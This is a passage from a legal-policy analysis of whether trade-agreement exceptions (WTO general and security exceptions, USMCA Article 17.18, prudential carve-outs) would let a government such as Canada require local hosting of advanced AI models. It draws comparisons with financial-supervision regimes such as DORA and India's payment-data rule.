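Nobody has litigated the public policy exception in a data clause, so a panel would look for guidance in WTO rulings on similar wording. *US – Gambling* is the most useful, because it concerned a ban on a service that foreign companies supplied over the internet.

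Antigua and Barbuda licensed companies that took bets from Americans online and by telephone, which three US federal statutes prohibited. The United States had opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" to supply from abroad in its GATS schedule, and the WTO Appellate Body concluded in 2005 that this commitment covered gambling.

The United States argued that its ban contained no number, so it was not one of the "numerical quotas" that the market access rule forbids. The Appellate Body answered that zero is a quantity, so a complete ban amounts to a "zero quota". It cited guidelines from the GATS negotiations, which described a nationality requirement for suppliers as equivalent to a quota of zero. The ban therefore breached the GATS, and the United States needed an exception to justify it.

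The United States relied on the exception for public morals and public order. The panel that first heard the case accepted that the statutes protected interests that were "vital and important in the highest degree". It found evidence connecting remote betting with money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and gambling by children. It did not accept a similar claim about organised crime, because the United States had offered no concrete evidence that remote betting was especially vulnerable to organised crime.

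The panel nevertheless rejected the defence. The United States had declined Antigua's invitation to negotiate, and the panel thought a government must explore such options before calling a ban necessary. The Appellate Body reversed this finding, reasoning that negotiation is a process with an uncertain result and so cannot serve as an alternative to compare with a ban.

The Appellate Body also explained that a panel assesses necessity objectively and need not accept the government's own description of its law. The panel considers how important the interest is, how much the law helps protect it, and how much the law restricts trade. It then compares the law with alternatives. An alternative counts only if it gives the government its chosen level of protection and is "reasonably available", which excludes options that exist only in theory, are prohibitively expensive or pose substantial technical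 difficulties.

The defending government presents evidence that its law is necessary. If the complaining government proposes an alternative, the defending government explains why that alternative would not work. It does not have to anticipate and refute every possible alternative. Antigua had proposed only negotiation, so the Appellate Body found the American statutes necessary.

It is unclear why a panel applying this test should weigh how important the interest is if a government may choose its own level of protection. A legal commentary on the case, *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, likewise describes an apparent contradiction in the Appellate Body's approach to necessity since an earlier case about beef in South Korea. For an AI law, this uncertainty matters most when the harm is severe but improbable, since a panel could emphasise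 either the government's chosen level of protection or the trade the law blocks.

The United States still lost because a separate law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or online. The United States argued that this civil statute could not have repealed the criminal bans by implication, but the panel was not persuaded, and the Appellate Body upheld that part of the panel's reasoning. The Appellate Body found only that the United States had failed to show that the bans applied equally to foreign and domestic companies, and did not decide whether domestic companies could lawfully take such bets.

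The Appellate Body was more lenient about enforcement. The panel had relied on five cases in which the United States had prosecuted one Antiguan operator but apparently not several domestic ones. The Appellate Body considered five cases too few to judge without knowing how many suppliers there were and why some were not prosecuted. A regulator that happened to inspect an American AI company first would therefore not defeat Canada's defence, but a law exempting a Canadian one might.

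### What Canada would have to prove about AI

Canada could invoke the defence before a catastrophe occurred. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), it allowed governments to use projections and reasoning to show what a measure would contribute in the future. Disagreement among researchers about the dangers of advanced AI would therefore not defeat the defence.

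Canada would find it harder to connect the danger to the location of the server. In *US – Gambling*, the panel found that remote supply itself increased the risks, because players were anonymous and isolated and new operators could enter the market easily. But a chatbot gives the same dangerous answer whether its server is in Vancouver or Virginia, so to defend Article 1, Canada would have to argue that location affects whether a regulator can see what a model is doing and stop it.

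Useful evidence would include a dated record of requests that providers refused or answered late, cases where the delay led to further harm, and inspections that found faults that outside testers had missed. The Tumbler Ridge case would be weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the delay came from disputes over legal authority and confidentiality, which a local server would not have resolved.

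The United States would propose alternatives. Canada could require each provider either to appoint a local representative with the power to hand over records or to give the regulator permanent remote access. It could fine companies that refuse and seize what their Canadian customers pay them. It could also order internet providers to block a service, though many users would get around the block.

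Canada's best answer would be to set a precise level of protection, such as the ability to stop a dangerous model within an hour, which a fine or a lawsuit would not achieve. But the panel would then examine how seriously Canada takes that target. If a provider could host the model in Canada and keep all the controls in California, officers might still be unable to stop it safely within an hour.

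Consistency with other Canadian laws would matter too. In the Korean beef case, the Appellate Body treated a government's use of milder measures against similar wrongdoing as a sign that a milder alternative was available. If Canada lets foreign companies run hospital or payment software from abroad under ordinary access rules, the United States would ask why a chatbot needs something stricter. Canada could answer that advanced models are less predictable and more widely useful to criminals, but it would need evidence for that too.

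Article 1 would be much easier to defend if it applied only to providers that had already refused access. It would then also look more like a penalty for non-cooperation than a localization law.

### The 46 failures in 48 attempts

Critics of digital trade agreements often cite *WTO General Exceptions* (Rangel, 2022), which found that governments had failed in 46 of 48 attempts to use the general exceptions as a defence in WTO disputes since the organisation began in 1995. Its publisher, Public Citizen, is an American consumer advocacy organisation that campaigns against such agreements.

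Rangel counted each dispute in which the final tribunal found a breach of WTO rules and then dealt with a general exception, and treated joined complaints as one case. The defences failed at different stages:

| Stage | Failed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the count | – | 48 |
| Tribunal considers the exception relevant | 8 | 40 |
| Measure fits a listed aim | 9 | 31 |
| Measure is "necessary" or "relates to" the aim | 17 | 14 |
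| Chapeau | 12 | 2 |

Both successes were American measures, one to protect sea turtles and the other dolphins, and both relied on the exception for exhaustible natural resources. Governments that only had to show that a measure "related to" its aim failed at that stage 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for those that had to show necessity. The public policy exceptions in the CPTPP and the USMCA belong with the stricter group. Rangel also found that the paragraph on compliance with other laws accounted for 35 percent of the exceptions that tribunals examined but 67 percent of the failures to fit a listed aim. This suggests that Canada could struggle to defend Article 2 under the equivalent GATS paragraph.

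Public Citizen's counts are not entirely consistent. Its 2015 total appears in the title *Only One of 44 Attempts to Use the GATT Article XX/GATS Article*. A Public Citizen (2019) paper reported two successes in 48 attempts and 48 rejections in 50 cases, in consecutive sentences. These discrepancies do not change the picture much. Japan's trade ministry, METI, which has no obvious reason to share Public Citizen's views, also tells Japanese companies that most policy justifications have failed.

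However, the count has several weaknesses as a forecast for AI laws. It includes only measures that had already breached a rule, so any government that lost the defence also lost the case. It therefore leaves out the asbestos dispute, in which Canada challenged a French ban. The panel accepted the health exception and the Appellate Body agreed, but France ultimately won because the Appellate Body found no breach. A health ministry would reasonably regard that dispute as evidence that the exception works. Governments also tend to bring cases they expect to win, so the disputes are not a fair sample of all regulation.

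In eight of the 46 failures, the tribunal thought the exception irrelevant, mostly because a different WTO agreement on food safety or product standards applied. In another twelve, including the gambling case against the United States, the government had shown that its measure was connected closely enough to a legitimate aim and lost only on the chapeau. Some of those defects could be fixed. In both the turtle and the dolphin disputes, the United States lost at first, then won after changing how it applied the measure.

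Rangel would answer that such defects are a normal result of political compromise, and that tribunals leave little room for public interest laws when they treat each compromise as unjustifiable discrimination. The necessity test did not become easier either, as the success rate at that stage fell from 40 percent to 35 percent after *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres*, which many scholars considered favourable to defending governments.

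In *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), Rangel, Vipra and Wallach repeated the count as an argument against the USMCA's public policy exception. The wording is similar enough to make the comparison fair, but most of the 48 disputes concerned goods and none concerned a data clause. The disputes show that a government should expect close scrutiny of its alternatives and exemptions, but not that a carefully drafted AI law has only a 4 percent chance of success.

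### Security exceptions

A government that invokes a security exception usually does not have to pass the necessity test. The WTO's exception lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. The GATS lists three: supplying a military establishment, nuclear materials, and war "or other emergency in international relations". *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, an academic review, observes that members had relied only on the emergency ground to justify such measures.

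The leading case is *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). From 2014 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, and from 2016 it required lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan to detour through Belarus. Russia claimed that it alone could judge its security and that the panel had no jurisdiction.

The panel disagreed. The listed circumstances limit the government's discretion, and the limits would be pointless if the government could decide for itself whether those circumstances existed. An emergency in international relations must therefore exist objectively. It generally means armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they create military interests or interests in law and public order.

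The panel gave governments more freedom on the remaining questions. A member generally defines its own essential security interests, though it must do so in good faith and may not simply relabel trade interests as security interests. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more clearly the member has to explain the interest. The measure must also be a plausible way of protecting that interest, but the member alone decides whether it is necessary. Russia met these conditions, largely because the United Nations General Assembly had recognised that the situation with Ukraine involved armed conflict.

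A government can fail even the plausibility requirement. In a 2020 case, Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar and then failed to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was stealing a Qatari company's sports programmes. The panel accepted that there was an emergency but saw no connection between protecting Saudi security and tolerating piracy.

The United States has never accepted that panels may review such claims. In 2018 it imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) explains that the United States responded by arguing that the words "which it considers" applied to the whole provision, including the circumstances. The American submission summarised in USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* relied partly on grammar. A government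 "takes" actions, so in the American view the reference to what is taken in time of war or emergency described the action that the government considered necessary.

In December 2022 the panels rejected the defence. They found no war or emergency behind the tariffs, according to Third World Network's account of the Chinese case. They held that an emergency must be comparable to war in its effect on international relations, and that worldwide overproduction of steel did not reach that level. Later that month another panel rejected the same defence of an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China".

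The Office of the US Trade Representative rejected the steel rulings, saying that the United States had held for over 70 years that the WTO could not review national security (USTR 2022). The government then decided to appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, a law firm's note, concluded that this put the disputes on hold indefinitely. The rulings are therefore persuasive but not binding on the United States.

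Many regional agreements avoid this argument by dropping the list of circumstances. The CPTPP and the USMCA let a member apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, whether or not there is an emergency. Some earlier US agreements went further. Under a footnote in the agreement with Peru, a panel must find that the exception applies whenever a party invokes it. All of these exceptions are self-judging, meaning that the state itself decides what its essential security requires, but they differ in how much room they leave panels to review that decision.

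| Wording | Who decides what is necessary | What a panel might still review |
|---|---|---|
| GATT and GATS | The state | Whether a listed circumstance exists, good faith and plausibility |
| CPTPP and USMCA | The state | Perhaps good faith and plausibility |
| US–Peru | The state | Nothing, once the state invokes the exception |
| RCEP data articles | The state | Nothing, because other members may not dispute the measure |

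The sample law does not fit the WTO's list well. A government could require local hosting for a model that serves its armed forces, but most users of advanced models are ordinary people and businesses. Neither a general fear of future AI disasters nor competition for AI leadership is an emergency in international relations. A large cyberattack by a hostile state using AI might be one, but the government must act during the emergency, so a permanent law passed when there was none would not qualify.

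The USMCA and CPTPP wording suits Canada much better. The Russia panel described essential security interests as those relating to a state's most basic functions, namely protecting its territory and people from external threats and keeping order at home. A model that could help someone break into a power grid or make a biological weapon affects these functions. Local hosting is a plausible way to gain some control over such a model, and plausibility is a much easier standard to meet than necessity. The exception also has no separate ban on discrimination.

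Canada would strengthen its case by limiting the law to models with specified dangerous capabilities. A threshold based on training computation covers many models used mostly for homework and office work, and a panel might question whether each of them threatens essential security.

The obstacle is mainly political, because Canada would be telling the United States, its closest military ally, that hosting an AI model there endangers Canadian security. American restrictions on data have been more selective. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025, which Rangel and colleagues describe, bars or limits transfers of bulk sensitive personal data to countries of concern. Canada has also suffered from broad security claims, which the United States used to justify the metal tariffs it applied to Canada for about a year from 2018. If Canada invoked security to regulate chatbots, it would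 find it harder to object the next time Washington invoked security to restrict steel imports.

### Proposals for new wording

The simplest proposal is to give AI an exception modelled on the one for financial supervision, which lets governments take measures for prudential reasons as long as the measures are not used to avoid their commitments. An AI version might read: "A party may adopt measures to protect the public from serious harm caused by advanced AI models, provided that it does not use them to avoid its obligations under this agreement." Canada would no longer have to prove that Article 1 was the least restrictive option, and the United States would instead have to argue that the law was a way of evading the data clauses.

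Bank supervisors, however, have decades of experience, common international standards and established ways of cooperating across borders, which help a panel tell a genuine prudential measure from protectionism. AI regulators are not yet in that position, and most middle powers have no AI regulator that can act on the results of a model evaluation. Until regulators develop comparable practice, an exception this broad could cover a great deal of industrial policy.

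Rangel's 2022 proposals would change the general exceptions themselves:

- adding more public interest aims to the list
- letting governments judge necessity for themselves, or requiring only that a measure be "designed and applied" to achieve its aim
- as a weaker option, keeping the necessity test but removing the comparison of how much measures restrict trade
- accepting a measure whose main motive is legitimate, even if some details favour domestic companies
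- making the complaining government prove discrimination

Adding more aims to the list would do little for the sample law, because the public policy exception is already open-ended, but changing the necessity test would help much more. Under a "designed and applied" standard, Article 1 would probably pass, since a panel would no longer ask whether remote access could achieve the same thing. Shifting the burden of proof could also have changed the outcome of *US – Gambling*. The United States lost because it could not show that its horse-racing law did not favor domestic suppliers, and Antigua might have found it just as hard to prove that it did.

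Existing agreements provide some models. Rangel, Vipra and Wallach compare the USMCA with the 2021 e-commerce agreement of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and with the EU's 2022 agreement with New Zealand. Neither of the latter two applies a necessity test to privacy rules, and Mercosur's exception has no such test at all, though both agreements forbid arbitrary discrimination. Governments can also exclude AI oversight from the data clauses, as the CPTPP excludes government information. The complaining government then has to show that the clauses cover the measure, and the defending government does not have to justify an excluded measure.

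Companies that sell AI services abroad have good reasons to want narrow exceptions. A developer can serve most of the world from a few data centres. If every government could require local hosting simply by citing safety, the developer would have to build or rent capacity in each country or leave that market. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could do this more easily than a new company, so a broad exception might strengthen the firms that regulators worry about most. It would also expose Canadian software companies to local hosting demands from other governments.

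The necessity test also helps regulators by making them consider, before they require a data centre, whether a cheaper measure such as a binding right of access would give them what they need. Strict exceptions have commercial value too. METI advises Japanese exporters that a foreign restriction defended on policy grounds is likely to breach WTO rules, which gives them an argument to take to their own government.

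But the business case depends on panels being able to recognise a real safety need, and the record on the general exceptions gives regulators some reason to doubt that they can. A narrow exception for AI oversight would reduce that doubt while restricting trade less than a self-judging one. It could list the aims it covers, such as stopping dangerous models and investigating serious incidents, and allow a regulator to require local servers when a provider has failed to give it timely access from abroad. Providers could then avoid localization by cooperating, and a panel would decide a factual question instead of making an open-ended judgment about necessity.

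## Financial supervision: access to records in place of local storage

Banks, insurers and payment companies in North America already work under a rule of this narrower kind. Under the supervisory access test in Article 17.18 of the USMCA, a government can require a foreign financial company to use local servers only while its regulators lack proper access to the records the company holds abroad. American regulators resisted any such limit until 2016, largely because of what happened when international firms failed.

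### Lehman Brothers and MF Global

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy in New York on 15 September 2008. It had run its trading as one business on shared computer systems, but its companies went through more than 75 separate insolvency proceedings around the world. In each country, an administrator or liquidator had to work out what the local company owned and owed, often from records on systems that another part of the group controlled. Barclays bought the North American business within days and took over many of those systems and the staff who understood them. Officials elsewhere then had to negotiate for data with Barclays, which owed their creditors nothing. Several of them signed a protocol on sharing information in 2009, but the administrators of Lehman's main London company declined to join.

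MF Global, an American futures broker, failed on 31 October 2011 with about $1.6 billion of customers' money missing. Its American trustee and the British administrators of its London affiliate spent more than a year disputing roughly $700 million that American customers had set aside for trading on foreign exchanges. The dispute was about money, so storing records locally would not have settled it. But the failure put foreign parts of the group under officials who answered to local courts and creditors. A bank's promise to send records from abroad is therefore least reliable when the bank fails, which is when regulators most need them.

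### How the United States changed its position

During the Trans-Pacific Partnership talks, American financial regulators did not want to depend on such promises. Negotiators left financial institutions out of the anti-localization clause, so any member could order a foreign bank to store its records locally. Jack Lew, then Treasury secretary, told the congressional trade committees that the independent regulators were responsible for this position, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Treasury Working With Companies, Regulators On TPP Financial Data Issue*. Financial companies objected strongly. The US Chamber of Commerce and others named the exclusion, tobacco and biologic medicines as three problems to resolve before Congress voted on the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TPP Financial Services Data Flows*.

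ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes data localization, argued against the exclusion in *Financial Data Does Not Need or Deserve Special Treatment in Trade Agreements* (2016). It said that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, had already fixed the access problems that Lehman exposed, and that regulators could still order local storage in a crisis under the agreement's prudential exception, which protects measures to keep the financial system safe. It worried more that other governments would use the American approach as a pretext for protectionism.

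Neither legal argument fully answered the regulators' concern. Dodd-Frank gave them more information about large firms, but an American statute cannot compel a British administrator to open a database. The prudential exception is a defence that a government raises after a trading partner complains, whereas under the exclusion there was no breach to complain about. ITIF's worry that other governments would imitate the exemption was better founded, since they could copy it without having the same reason for it.

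On 25 May 2016 Lew proposed a compromise for future agreements. It would bar governments from requiring localization when their regulators had access to information abroad, and from restricting transfers within the scope of a company's licence. Regulators would also have to engage with a company before requiring localization. ITIF would have preferred no special rule for finance, but its *TPP's Financial Data Carve Out* (2016) accepted the plan as a middle ground that made localization a last resort.

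The US government did not want to reopen the finished TPP text, so it planned to add the new rule through a separate negotiation, the Trade in Services Agreement. According to Jones Day's *Financial Services* (2016), that agreement would have covered eight of the twelve TPP countries, leaving out Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam. BNA's *TPP Data Issue Basically ‘Resolved,’ USTR Says* (2016) reported that the US Trade Representative, Michael Froman, said in June 2016 that the issue was "basically" resolved. But the services talks stopped later that year, and the United States soon left the TPP. The remaining members kept the old exclusion, so the CPTPP's anti-localization clause still does not protect foreign banks. The USMCA and the digital agreement between the United States and Japan do include the compromise.

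### Article 17.18 step by step

The article protects financial institutions that a partner's investors control, as well as suppliers that serve customers across the border under a licence, registration or similar authorization. An American insurer with a licensed branch in Toronto, for example, might keep its Canadian claims records in Ohio.

By default, Canada may not require the insurer to use or locate computing facilities in Canada as a condition of doing business there. This is the wording of the general anti-localization clause.

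The ban applies only "so long as" Canada's financial regulators have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to the information in Ohio. The text does not define these four words (International Trade Administration, 2023). "Immediate" presumably rules out requests that must first go through a foreign court. "Direct" suggests that the insurer's head office should not be able to decide, request by request, what the regulator sees. Access must cover the information underlying the company's transactions and operations, so a monthly summary would not be complete. It must also cover records on a contractor's servers, so an insurer that rents cloud storage has to secure the regulator's access in its contract with the cloud company.

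If access fails, Canada must give the insurer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem before requiring local servers. This duty applies only "to the extent practicable". A regulator could fairly give a healthy company several weeks to repair a broken connection, but in a collapse like Lehman's it might give a few hours or none.

If the insurer still does not provide access, Canada may require it to use facilities in Canada or in another country where Canadian regulators do have access. A footnote allows this "so long as" access is missing, so the requirement should end once access returns. The third-country option could matter a good deal when the law of the insurer's home country blocks access. If an American court sealed the records in Ohio, a duplicate in Ireland might satisfy Canada for less than a new data centre in Ontario would cost.

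Canada can also require an insurer to get approval before sending information to a particular recipient, and it can supervise the insurer's plans for keeping its computers running in an emergency. The definitions in Global Affairs Canada's text of the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* exclude the servers of stock exchanges and of systems that clear and settle payments, so the ban on local storage requirements does not stop Canada from requiring a clearing system to run on servers in the country.

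Unlike the security exception, Article 17.18 of the USMCA does not contain the words "it considers", so a panel can decide for itself whether a regulator had access. The panel's chair must have experience in financial services law or practice. No panel appears to have ruled on the article yet, so the meaning of "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing" access remains open.

Canada had to change its own practice. Its Bank Act required banks to keep certain records in the country, and the United States had made removing such rules a priority in the negotiations, according to a legal note on Mondaq. Canada obtained a one-year delay for its existing measures. After that, Norton Rose Fulbright's *USMCA impact on digital trade* explains, foreign institutions would no longer need computing facilities in Canada if Canadian authorities had ongoing access to the records abroad. Swedlove (2020), in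 a piece for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, gives the example of a bank using cloud storage that has no obvious geographic location. The access test works well here because the regulator only has to know whether it can open the records.

The test is less helpful to a government that fears losing the service itself. ITIF's *USMCA data and digital trade provisions status check* (2021) describes a Mexican proposal to localize payment data on national security grounds. Mexican officials reportedly modeled it on Russia, which had localized payment data and built its own card system after sanctions over Crimea. ITIF considered the proposal a clear breach of Article 17.18 and saw no real threat of sanctions against Mexico. But even full access to records would not prevent a foreign government from ordering a payment network to stop serving the country. Such fears, which also arise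 for governments that depend on foreign AI models, should be addressed under the security exception or in rules on business continuity.

### The Indonesian version

The United States put the same four words into its ART with Indonesia. Article 2.29 of the third annex, which the World Trade Institute reproduces, makes them the condition on Indonesia's promise not to require onshore data processing, "particularly in the financial space".

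The word "particularly" suggests that the promise goes beyond finance. If it does, it also covers Article 1 of the sample law. Indonesia could answer that the promise appears in an article titled "International Payment Networks and Chip Standards", after a sentence about credit card transactions, and so extends only to businesses close to payments. The broader American reading seems stronger, because a drafter who wanted to limit the promise to payments could have written "in the financial sector".

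A broad reading would also help Indonesia in one respect, because the Indonesian text refers to "the country's authorities", while Article 17.18 of the USMCA refers to financial regulatory authorities. An Indonesian AI regulator could therefore insist on full access to a foreign provider's information, and Indonesia could require onshore processing if the provider refused. The Indonesian text bars only requirements to process data onshore, so it does not clearly prevent a rule that a copy of the records must stay in Indonesia.

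Unlike the USMCA parties, Indonesia does not have to give a company time to restore access or consider a third country. But its separate promise on American insurers' data has no access condition. Read literally, Indonesia could demand local processing from an uncooperative card network but not from an uncooperative insurer. The GATS prudential exception would not necessarily help, because it is a defence to claims under the GATS and does not automatically apply to a separate agreement.

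The background to Article 2.29 is a dispute about market share as well as supervision. A 2017 regulation by Bank Indonesia, the central bank, routed domestic card payments through local switching companies. Its preamble refers to national interests, risk management and customer protection. In late 2018 American trade officials, acting at the request of Mastercard and Visa, persuaded Indonesia to loosen the rule for credit cards, according to the Reuters report *U.S. helps Mastercard, Visa score victory in Indonesia in global lobbying effort* (Suroyo, Kalra and Potkin, 2019). Article 2.29 would make that concession a treaty duty.

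In Indonesia, Infobank News' *Indonesia-US Trade Agreement* (2026) called Article 2.29 the devil in the details of the agreement, which the two countries signed on 19 February 2026. The Jakarta Post's opinion piece *When data flows, can banking supervision follow* (2026) asked whether banking supervision would still have full legal effect once data had left the country. The access condition partly answers this objection, since Indonesia may demand onshore processing if its supervisors cannot see the records, but it gives Indonesian courts no power over a data centre in Virginia. Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still described the agreement as "proposed" on 7 October 2026.

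### India's payment-data rule

India had the same supervisory aim and chose local storage. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gave payment companies six months to start storing all data relating to their payment systems only in India. It said it needed "unfettered" supervisory access to data held by the companies and their contractors. Companies could also keep abroad a copy of the data on the foreign part of an international transaction. In 2019 the bank clarified that they could process domestic payments abroad too, as long as they deleted the foreign copy and brought the data back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first.

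The central bank enforced the rule in 2021 by barring American Express and Diners Club from adding new domestic customers to their networks from 1 May, and Mastercard from 22 July. Existing cardholders could keep using their cards. The bank lifted the ban on Diners Club that November, on Mastercard in June 2022, and on American Express in August 2022.

India could act this firmly partly because it had signed no trade agreement with a strong anti-localization clause. Under Article 17.18, it would have had to show that its supervisors lacked access to the data abroad, and then give each company a chance to provide that access, before requiring local storage. A foreign card network could have kept its servers abroad by giving Indian supervisors access to the records.

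The bans also show that the central bank's power came from its authority over companies that needed its permission to operate payment systems in India. Those companies had a large market to lose, and the central bank did not seize a server or ask an American court for help. It could have used the same penalty to enforce a duty to provide access to records stored abroad.

| Rule | Who is covered | When the government may require local servers |
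|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Financial institutions fall outside the anti-localization clause | At any time, as far as that clause is concerned |
| USMCA Article 17.18 | Foreign-controlled financial institutions and licensed cross-border suppliers | When regulators lack access and the company has had a chance to restore it |
| Indonesia ART Article 2.29 | Not specified, "particularly" finance | When the authorities lack access |
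| India's 2018 rule | Operators of payment systems | Local storage is always required |

### The prudential exception

Financial regulators can also use a much broader exception than those available for ordinary digital services. The GATS annex on financial services lets a WTO member take measures "for prudential reasons", such as protecting depositors or keeping the financial system stable. The exception does not explicitly require a measure to be necessary, but if a measure breaches the agreement, the member may not use it to avoid its commitments.

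The main case is *Argentina – Financial Services*. Panama complained about eight Argentine measures that treated countries more strictly if they did not cooperate with Argentina on tax transparency. Argentina invoked the prudential exception for two of them, which concerned reinsurance and access to its capital market.

In 2015 the panel interpreted the exception broadly. A prudential reason is a preventive or precautionary one, so a government can act before a risk becomes imminent, and it has considerable freedom to choose its prudential aims. But the measure must have a rational relationship of cause and effect with its aim, and the panel judged this from the measure's design and structure. Argentina failed this part of the test. One obvious weakness was that a country could get onto Argentina's list of cooperative countries merely by opening negotiations on the exchange of tax information.

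On appeal in 2016, the Appellate Body reversed the panel's reasoning on discrimination, so Argentina avoided a finding of breach. It also rejected Panama's argument that the exception covers only domestic regulation in a narrow sense, holding that it can cover any type of measure affecting the supply of financial services. It did not review the panel's "rational relationship" test, which remains useful guidance but has less authority than an Appellate Body ruling.

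The USMCA's prudential exception, Article 17.11, applies to the whole agreement apart from nine chapters on trade in goods, so it also covers the digital trade chapter. Canada could therefore require banks to use only AI models hosted in Canada to approve loans, for example, and defend the rule on prudential grounds even though the general anti-localization clause has no public policy exception. It would need to show a rational link between hosting the models in Canada and the safety of the banks. If Canadian supervisors already had full access to the banks' records and a tested plan for replacing the model in an emergency, the United States could plausibly argue that Canada was using the rule to avoid its commitments.

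This would not help Canada with a consumer chatbot. The sample law does not become a prudential measure just because some users ask about their savings.

### Supervising the companies that supply the banks

A bank can give its regulator access only to what it controls, and banks now depend on cloud companies that run much of their technology. Two recent regimes, in the European Union and the UK, let financial regulators supervise those companies directly. Regulators under both regimes have to deal with large American suppliers, but neither regime requires local storage.

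The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to keep registers of their technology contracts. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used these registers to identify critical suppliers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They consider how a supplier's failure would affect the financial system, how important the institutions that use it are, how far those institutions rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. A supplier has six weeks to object to being designated critical, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*.

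On 18 November 2025 the authorities published a first list of 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud providers, data-centre operators, network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

Financial companies may keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of its designation. For the first suppliers designated, that period ended on 18 November 2026. The large cloud companies already had EU subsidiaries. A subsidiary gives supervisors a company to question and fine, but the supplier can still run its services on servers outside the EU. DORA's preamble states that the regulation "does not impose a data localisation obligation".

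One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer for each supplier. It can demand information, inspect premises and issue recommendations. If a supplier does not cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. As a last resort, national supervisors can require banks to suspend or end their use of a supplier that does not address serious risks.

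The overseer can inspect sites outside the EU under stricter conditions. It must be unable to achieve its aims through the supplier's EU subsidiary or premises. The site must serve EU financial companies, the supplier must consent, and the foreign country's authorities must be notified and raise no objection. If any of these conditions fails, the overseer works from the facts and documents it has and records the consequences in its recommendations. EU supervisors therefore have no unconditional right to enter a data centre in Virginia, but they have considerable leverage over a company that wants to keep its European banking customers.

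The first results are mostly organisational. The supervisors' annual report for 2025 lists the designations and new tools for coordinating responses to cyber incidents, according to *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings* (Sikder, 2026). These results do not yet show whether a foreign supplier would hand over records that its own government wanted to keep secret.

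The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created a similar regime, except that the finance ministry, HM Treasury, designates the suppliers. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervise them. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Treasury named Amazon's Luxembourg company and the Irish companies of Google and Microsoft, so a supplier does not need a British subsidiary to be designated.

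The suppliers must submit annual self-assessments, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* reports that they must also run scenario tests and report incidents in stages to the regulators and the affected financial companies, and that the regulators can commission reviews by outside experts. Banks remain responsible for their own outsourcing. Reporting in stages would suit AI incidents too, since a provider usually knows that something has gone wrong well before it knows why.

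The UK regime may reach AI developers first. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the July designations but noted that the government may need to consider specific AI firms as banks use AI more. A designation would cover an AI company only for its services to the financial sector, so it would not give a regulator power over the same model's conversations with teenagers.

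An AI regulator that copied these regimes would also have to check a separate rule in the CPTPP and the USMCA, which forbids members from requiring a foreign company to set up a local office or subsidiary as a condition of supplying services across the border. A Canadian version of DORA's subsidiary rule would therefore avoid the anti-localization clause but raise a problem under this one. The USMCA's financial chapter suggests a milder option. According to a footnote, Canada requires cross-border financial suppliers to appoint a local agent with power of attorney. An agent can receive orders and answer for the company even if the company has no office or server in Canada.

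### Agreements between supervisors

Supervisors also rely on each other, usually under a memorandum of understanding that sets out how each will answer the other's requests, protect confidential material and give notice of visits. Most memoranda are not legally binding, so their value depends on the domestic powers behind them. British and EU financial regulators signed one on critical technology suppliers in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). The two sides supervise some of the same cloud companies and would otherwise investigate the same outage separately.

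Financial regulators built this system over decades. The Basel Committee, which coordinates banking supervision, was formed in 1974 after the failure of a German bank caused losses in several countries. In 2002 the international organisation of securities regulators adopted a common memorandum, which about 130 authorities have since signed. To join, a regulator has to show that its law lets it obtain bank and brokerage records and share them with foreign regulators. A signatory therefore knows in advance that its foreign counterpart can answer a request.

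Cooperation can still fail when a government wants to protect its companies' records. For years China did not let the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, fully inspect Chinese auditors of companies listed in New York. Congress passed a law in 2020 that threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and the board's inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. In December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time, meaning that its inspectors chose which audits to examine, saw the working papers without redactions and interviewed the auditors directly.

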